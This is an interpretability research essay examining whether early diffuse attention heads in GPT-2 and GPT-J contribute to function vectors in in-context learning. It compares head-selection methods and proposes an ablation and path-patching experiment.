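Some evidence suggests that models combine examples in roughly this way. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples, and the weighted sums Wang and colleagues fitted in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* support this conjecture.

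Attention can supply a task vector in the first layer, at least in a toy model. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of states, where the task was to infer which set of transition probabilities produced each sequence. The researchers saved an attention layer's output on one sequence and inserted it into a run on another. The model then predicted the next state from the second sequence's current state but the first sequence's transition probabilities. In one of the trained models, this worked with the first attention layer's output. The result supports the claims about content and use, but only for a whole layer in a model with one kind of task.

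### Averaging the examples or averaging everything

A prompt with ten examples like "hot: cold," followed by a query has about 42 tokens, ten of which are example outputs. The next table assumes that each output token carries a task vector of length 1 and that every token adds independent noise of length 1.

| Attention from the final colon | Weight on the outputs | Entropy | Task signal divided by noise |
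|---|---|---|---|
| Equal over the ten outputs | 100% | 3.3 bits | 3.2 |
| Equal over all 42 tokens | 24% | 5.4 bits | 1.5 |
| Equal over all 42 tokens and 800 earlier ones | 1.2% | 9.7 bits | 0.34 |

A head that averages the whole prompt therefore keeps a weaker but usable task signal, and loses most of it if the examples follow a long unrelated text.

Todd and colleagues found that GPT-J's function-vector heads attend mainly to the example outputs, which makes them closer to the top row. The top row's entropy is 62% of the maximum for 42 tokens, which would pass the 50% threshold that Chen and colleagues used for high-entropy heads. A head can therefore count as diffuse whether or not it selects the tokens it averages.

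A first-layer head can't make that selection reliably. Apart from the effect of position, its key and value for "cold" are the same whether "cold" is an input or an output, and whatever word is paired with it. Consider these two prompts:

- "hot: cold, cold: hot, early: late, late: early, big:"
- "hot: hot, cold: cold, early: early, late: late, big:"

One prompt's examples are antonyms and the other's are copies, so the right answers are "small" and "big". But both prompts contain the same words equally often, so a first-layer head that averages evenly writes almost the same vector on both, and later layers can't use its output to determine which task to perform. Its output can distinguish tasks only when their vocabularies differ, for instance when capital-city prompts contain many place names.

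That argument doesn't apply from the second layer on. Earlier heads may have copied information about "hot" to the position of "cold", and an even average over such positions could reflect the relation between the two words.

### Where the known function-vector heads are

The ten heads that Todd and colleagues selected in GPT-J are L8H0, L8H1, L9H2, L9H14, L11H0, L12H10, L13H13, L14H9, L15H5 and L24H6. GPT-J has 28 layers, so the earliest are 29% of the way through the model. That depth corresponds to around layer 14 of GPT-2 XL, well past the early diffuse layers. None of the ten is in the last three layers.

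The evidence on depth is less direct for GPT-2. Yin and Steinhardt found function-vector heads slightly deeper than induction heads on average across 12 models, including all four GPT-2 sizes. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) places the five strongest induction heads of GPT-2 large in layers 16 to 22 of 36. If GPT-2 large follows the general pattern, most of its function-vector heads should be well beyond the early layers.

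However, the standard selection procedure can miss first-layer heads that carry information about the task. Shuffling the answers keeps the same words, so a first-layer head that averages evenly over them gives nearly the same output and scores near zero, even if that output identifies the task's vocabulary and later layers use it. The head's absence from the list is evidence that it doesn't convey the relation between inputs and outputs, but not that it conveys nothing about the task.

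Davidson and colleagues avoided shuffling when they searched for heads that respond to instructions. The heads they selected tended to be earlier in post-trained models than in base models, but both sets were in the middle layers, so this is not evidence about the first layers.

One analysis, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), does rank three first-layer heads (L0H1, L0H4 and L0H6) among its ten most important. The other seven are in layers 4 to 7. The prompts labeled words by part of speech, such as "tree:noun, run:verb, quickly:adverb, ire:". The researchers shuffled the labels and then restored each head's clean output at the token "ire". The model appears to be GPT-2 small, where L0H6 is one of the six averaging heads.

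Averaging doesn't easily explain the result for L0H6. Moving "adverb" from the third example to the first puts it eight tokens further from "ire". With a decay constant of 50 tokens, its weight falls by only 15%, and other labels move closer. The result for L0H1 is equally puzzling because that head mostly attends to the current token, which is "ire" in both prompts. The result for L0H4 makes more sense, since the most recent label is within its five-token window. Without effect sizes compared with those of random heads, the list only weakly supports the strong version.

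### Why the last layer is an unlikely source

A function vector works by triggering computation in later layers, which is probably why the vectors that Todd and colleagues added lost most of their effect when added near the output. In GPT-2 XL, layer 47 is the last layer, so a head there can trigger computation only in that layer's MLP. For a head in layer 46, only one later layer of attention could respond to its output.

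A last-layer head could still help with a task by directly raising the logits of a whole category, such as every capital city. This wouldn't single out the capital of a particular country unless that answer was already in the residual stream.

### Selecting heads by mean-field deviation

Adler and colleagues tested a way of finding function-vector heads that doesn't use shuffled prompts. They start, as the causal method does, from each head's average output on few-shot prompts for a task, $\bar a^{\,t}$. They then subtract a corpus average *b*, the head's mean output at colons in ordinary text:

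$$r^{\,t}=\bar a^{\,t}-b$$

They select the ten heads with the longest $r^{\,t}$ and add those vectors to a prompt with no examples.

Once the corpus averages are available, measuring $r^{\,t}$ takes one run per few-shot prompt. The causal method takes much more compute because it runs the model once for every combination of head and shuffled prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, with 208 heads and ten shuffled prompts, that is 2,080 runs per task.

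Adler and colleagues split 60 word pairs for each task three times, using 20 pairs to extract the vectors and 40 to test them. They compared the methods in GPT-J and Gemma-2-2B, testing each choice of heads with both types of vector. The vector was either the heads' raw average output or that output's deviation from the corpus average.

The table compares the deviation method with the ten published heads in GPT-J. It gives the share of zero-shot queries that the model answers correctly after the intervention.

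| Task | Heads in both sets of ten | Published heads, raw | Published heads, deviation | Deviation-selected heads, raw | Deviation-selected heads, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 7 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Capitals | 5 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Past tense | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Two random sets of ten from 448 heads would share 0.2 heads on average, so an overlap of four to seven is substantial. Vectors from random heads scored 0.00 to 0.01. When Adler and colleagues reran the causal method on each task separately, it recovered only seven or eight of the published ten, because the published set comes from an average over about 40 tasks.

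The two methods agree much less in Gemma-2-2B, where AIE (average indirect effect) is the causal score.

| Task | Heads in both sets of ten | AIE heads, raw | AIE heads, deviation | Deviation-selected heads, raw | Deviation-selected heads, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 2 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Capitals | 2–3 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 3 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
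| Country to language | 2 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Country to currency | 2–3 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 2 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Neither way of choosing heads is consistently better. Heads selected by deviation failed on capitals and currencies but did better than the AIE heads on the past tense and translation. For the AIE heads, subtracting the corpus average helped on every task except capitals, where it made no difference. The raw average probably disturbs later layers because it adds each head's constant part a second time.

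These figures depend on where the vectors are added. The results in the table come from adding one summed vector at a single layer. When Adler and colleagues instead added each head's vector at that head's own layer, average accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.57, and the deviation-selected heads reached 0.20 on capitals. The comparison between the two selection methods changed only slightly.

The evidence for the method is good but limited. Each score comes from 120 answers covering only 60 different word pairs, so it is less certain than a score from 120 independent answers. Adler and colleagues also argue that subtracting the corpus average is essential for finding the right heads, because ranking heads by raw output length scored 0.00 on capitals in Gemma. But ranking by deviation did little better on that task, which weakens this evidence.

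In Gemma-2-2B, ranking heads by deviation favoured layers 6 to 9 of 26, which are earlier than the AIE heads' layers (12 to 15) but still not among the first few. This is the most useful result for the hypothesis about diffuse heads. It counts against the strong version more than the AIE result alone does, because ranking by deviation could have found an early averaging head. A prompt full of place names should shift such a head's output at a colon away from its usual average there.

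The ranking doesn't settle whether diffuse heads supply the function vectors, because it depends on vector length, and averaging shortens the part of a head's output that varies. An early head could output a short vector that identifies the task and still rank below a middle-layer head with a longer output.

### Heads whose output is predictable

If $r^{\,t}$ is close to zero on every task, the head writes nearly the same vector *b* for all of them. It would add *b* to the function vectors for antonyms, capitals and plurals alike, which wouldn't help distinguish them, so the claim about content would be false for that head.

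A first-layer averager with a mean-field deviation near zero could still have a large $r^{\,t}$ on capital-city prompts, because the mean-field prediction changes with the words in the text.

Two of the six averaging heads in GPT-2 small, L0H2 and L0H10, have deviations near zero. Adler and colleagues classify both as duplicate-token heads, which always attend to tokens of the same type as the current one. If so, they are poor candidates for collecting the task at the final colon of a few-shot prompt, because they would attend only to colons, whose value vectors in the first layer contain nothing about the surrounding examples. The heads could still write useful averages at other positions. Gibson found that they otherwise attend fairly evenly, but this has not been reconciled with the claim that they always attend to duplicates.

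Predictable heads can also be necessary for in-context learning without forming the function vector. Previous-token heads rank near the bottom by deviation, but induction heads depend on them. Adler and colleagues suggest a general pattern in which early heads apply the same rule at every position, and later heads look up the results when the context makes them relevant. A head that applies the same rule everywhere can still attend very sharply, as previous-token heads do. An early averaging head could also fit this pattern, and that possibility is essentially the weak version of the hypothesis.

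### Function vectors in GPT-2

GPT-2 small can do some of these tasks from examples. Adler and colleagues measured 73% accuracy on 48 prompts with five examples each, covering antonyms, capitals, past tenses, plurals and capitalisation. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 60–85%. On the larger sets of word pairs, accuracy was 54% for capitals and 90% for past tenses.

Function vectors don't transfer these abilities well. When Adler and colleagues added the deviation vector for capitals, GPT-2 small named a capital city on all 120 zero-shot queries, but only one was correct. The raw average never produced a capital. The past-tense vector did better, with 22% accuracy, perhaps because the past tense is often a small change to the query.

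The vector therefore seems to specify the kind of answer without connecting it to the query. To check whether it only contained the cities from the examples, Adler and colleagues used the J-lens, a method for estimating which words a vector at a given layer favours. In L10H3, the head whose output was easiest to decode on this task, cities from the extraction set had a median rank of 9 in the vocabulary. Capitals that appeared nowhere in the task had a median rank of 34, compared with about 21,000 for unrelated words. So the vector represents capitals in general, and those in the examples slightly more strongly.

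A diffuse head could easily supply a category like this by averaging many words, but the heads that Adler and colleagues found easiest to decode on capitals and past tenses are in layers 8 to 11, the last four of 12. The best one for past tenses, L11H5, is in the last layer, so it can influence the prediction but can't supply a vector to later heads.

Yin and Steinhardt got their more positive result in the GPT-2 models using prompts whose shuffled examples already show the category and format, so the two results may be compatible. GPT-2's narrow heads could also limit the vectors. Yin and Steinhardt tentatively suggest that function vectors are stronger in models whose heads are wide for the model's size. The highest scores came from Pythia models with heads 128 and 256 numbers wide, compared with 64 in every GPT-2 model.

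### The weak version

The best evidence about how GPT-2 XL itself uses examples comes from *Label Words are Anchors* (2023), which studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on four text-classification datasets. It concludes that shallow layers gather information about each example at the position of its label, and that deep layers collect it to make the prediction.

In the deep layers, attention from the final position to the label words predicted the model's answer fairly well, with a score approaching 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shallow layers contributed almost nothing to this measure. This suggests that in GPT-2 XL, early layers matter mainly for what they write at the examples, and later layers bring the result to the final position. That fits the weak version and counts against the idea that early heads deliver the task directly. It doesn't show that diffuse heads do the early gathering,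 because local heads that link each label to its own text could do it instead.

Other findings fit the weak version but have the same limitation. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* shows that earlier layers pass information between examples, but not which heads do so. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors also depend on a prompt's format, which is the kind of information an early average could provide.

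In GPT-2 small, L9H8 appears to move topic information. Adler and colleagues decoded the eight outputs where this head departed furthest from its mean field, and all eight matched the document's topic. On capital-city prompts, the head output words related to the country in the prompt, such as "Swedish" for Sweden. L9H8 could be one route from an early average of topic words to the final prediction, but nobody has traced its input back to the averaging heads.

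No published study appears to have used path patching from early diffuse heads to function-vector heads, or ablated the diffuse heads as a group and measured few-shot accuracy. The closest test is mean-field replacement in GPT-2 small, which ruined few-shot performance but changed every head at once.

### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would use two kinds of prompt pair. In the first kind, like the antonym and copying prompts above, both prompts contain the same words equally often but set different tasks. In the second kind, such as capitals and antonyms, the prompts differ in both task and vocabulary. The output of a first-layer averaging head should differ only between prompts in the second kind of pair. The experiment would also vary the order of the examples from pair to pair, because these heads give recent words slightly more weight.

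The antonym task is near the limit of what GPT-2 small can do, so it would be better to use GPT-2 XL and include only prompts where it gets both answers right. The experiment could then proceed in five steps.

1. Identify heads in the first eight layers with broad kernels and weak dependence on content, measured on long texts without the first token. These form the diffuse group.
2. Find the function-vector heads in the same model by causal effect. As a check on the blind spot for averaging heads, repeat the selection with unrelated examples instead of shuffled ones, and rank heads by deviation too.
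3. Patch the outputs of the diffuse group from one prompt of each pair into the other.
4. Mean-ablate the group, with the mean taken over many tasks. Then repeat the ablation while holding the function-vector heads at their normal outputs.
5. Use path patching to send the group's altered output only to the function-vector heads, separately through their queries and keys and through their values.

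The two versions make different predictions.

| Test | Strong version | Weak version | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the group's average outputs to a zero-shot prompt | The model performs the task | At most, the kind of answer changes | No task-related change |
| Patch between prompts with matched words | The model switches tasks | Little change | Little change |
| Patch between prompts with different vocabulary | The model switches tasks | The function vector and the kind of answer shift | No task-related change |
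| Ablate the group | Few-shot accuracy falls, even with function-vector heads held normal | Few-shot accuracy falls, but holding those heads normal restores most of it | No selective loss |
| Patch only the paths into function-vector heads | Explains little of the group's effect | Explains much of the group's effect | No task-related change |

The strong version could still be true of layers 1 to 7 but not layer 0, so the experiment should test layer 0 separately. In the path-patching step, extracting a function vector from each prompt, as in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, would let us measure directly how much the group's output changes the vector.

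The claim about selectivity needs a measure that doesn't confuse a loss of task information with a general loss of ability. Let $L$ be the loss on the right answer after correct, shuffled or unrelated examples:

$$B_{\text{relation}}=L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{correct}},\qquad B_{\text{category}}=L_{\text{unrelated}}-L_{\text{shuffled}}$$

Suppose the loss is 1.0 nats after correct examples and 3.0 after shuffled ones, so the benefit of the relation is 2.0 nats. If ablation raises these losses to 1.6 and 3.6, the benefit is still 2.0 and the damage is not specific to the relation. If it raises them to 2.2 and 3.4, the benefit falls to 1.2. The strong version predicts that ablation reduces both benefits, while the weak version predicts that it mainly reduces the category benefit if the averages contain only information about topic and vocabulary.

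These differences need checking against the losses themselves, because Olsson and colleagues found that damaging a model's ordinary predictions can make context appear more useful. The change in loss on ordinary text is another comparison.

The diffuse heads need to be ablated as a group. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated only 4.7% of the benefit from repetition in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. Similar compensation by other heads could hide the effect of removing only a few diffuse heads. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues give preliminary evidence in *Progress on Attention* that the features computed by attention are often spread over several heads and layers. In an 18-layer model, a method restricted to one head per feature needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. The ablated group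 should therefore include diffuse heads from several layers.

Large groups make it harder to find a fair control. In GPT-2 small, the six averaging heads are half of layer 0, so the only same-sized control from that layer is the other six. Those six include the duplicate-token and local heads, which have important functions of their own, and L0H11, which resembles the averaging heads. Ablating three heads at a time would allow 20 groups from each half. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads per layer, so a control can have the same number of heads in each layer as the diffuse group, as long as that group includes no more than 12 heads from any layer.

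The experiment also needs to treat the function-vector heads that support the right answer separately from those that oppose it, because Wang found that their effects can cancel. It needs far more than 48 prompts. At 73% accuracy, estimating the score to within three percentage points takes about 840 independent prompts, although comparing the same prompts before and after ablation would reduce the number needed to detect a change.
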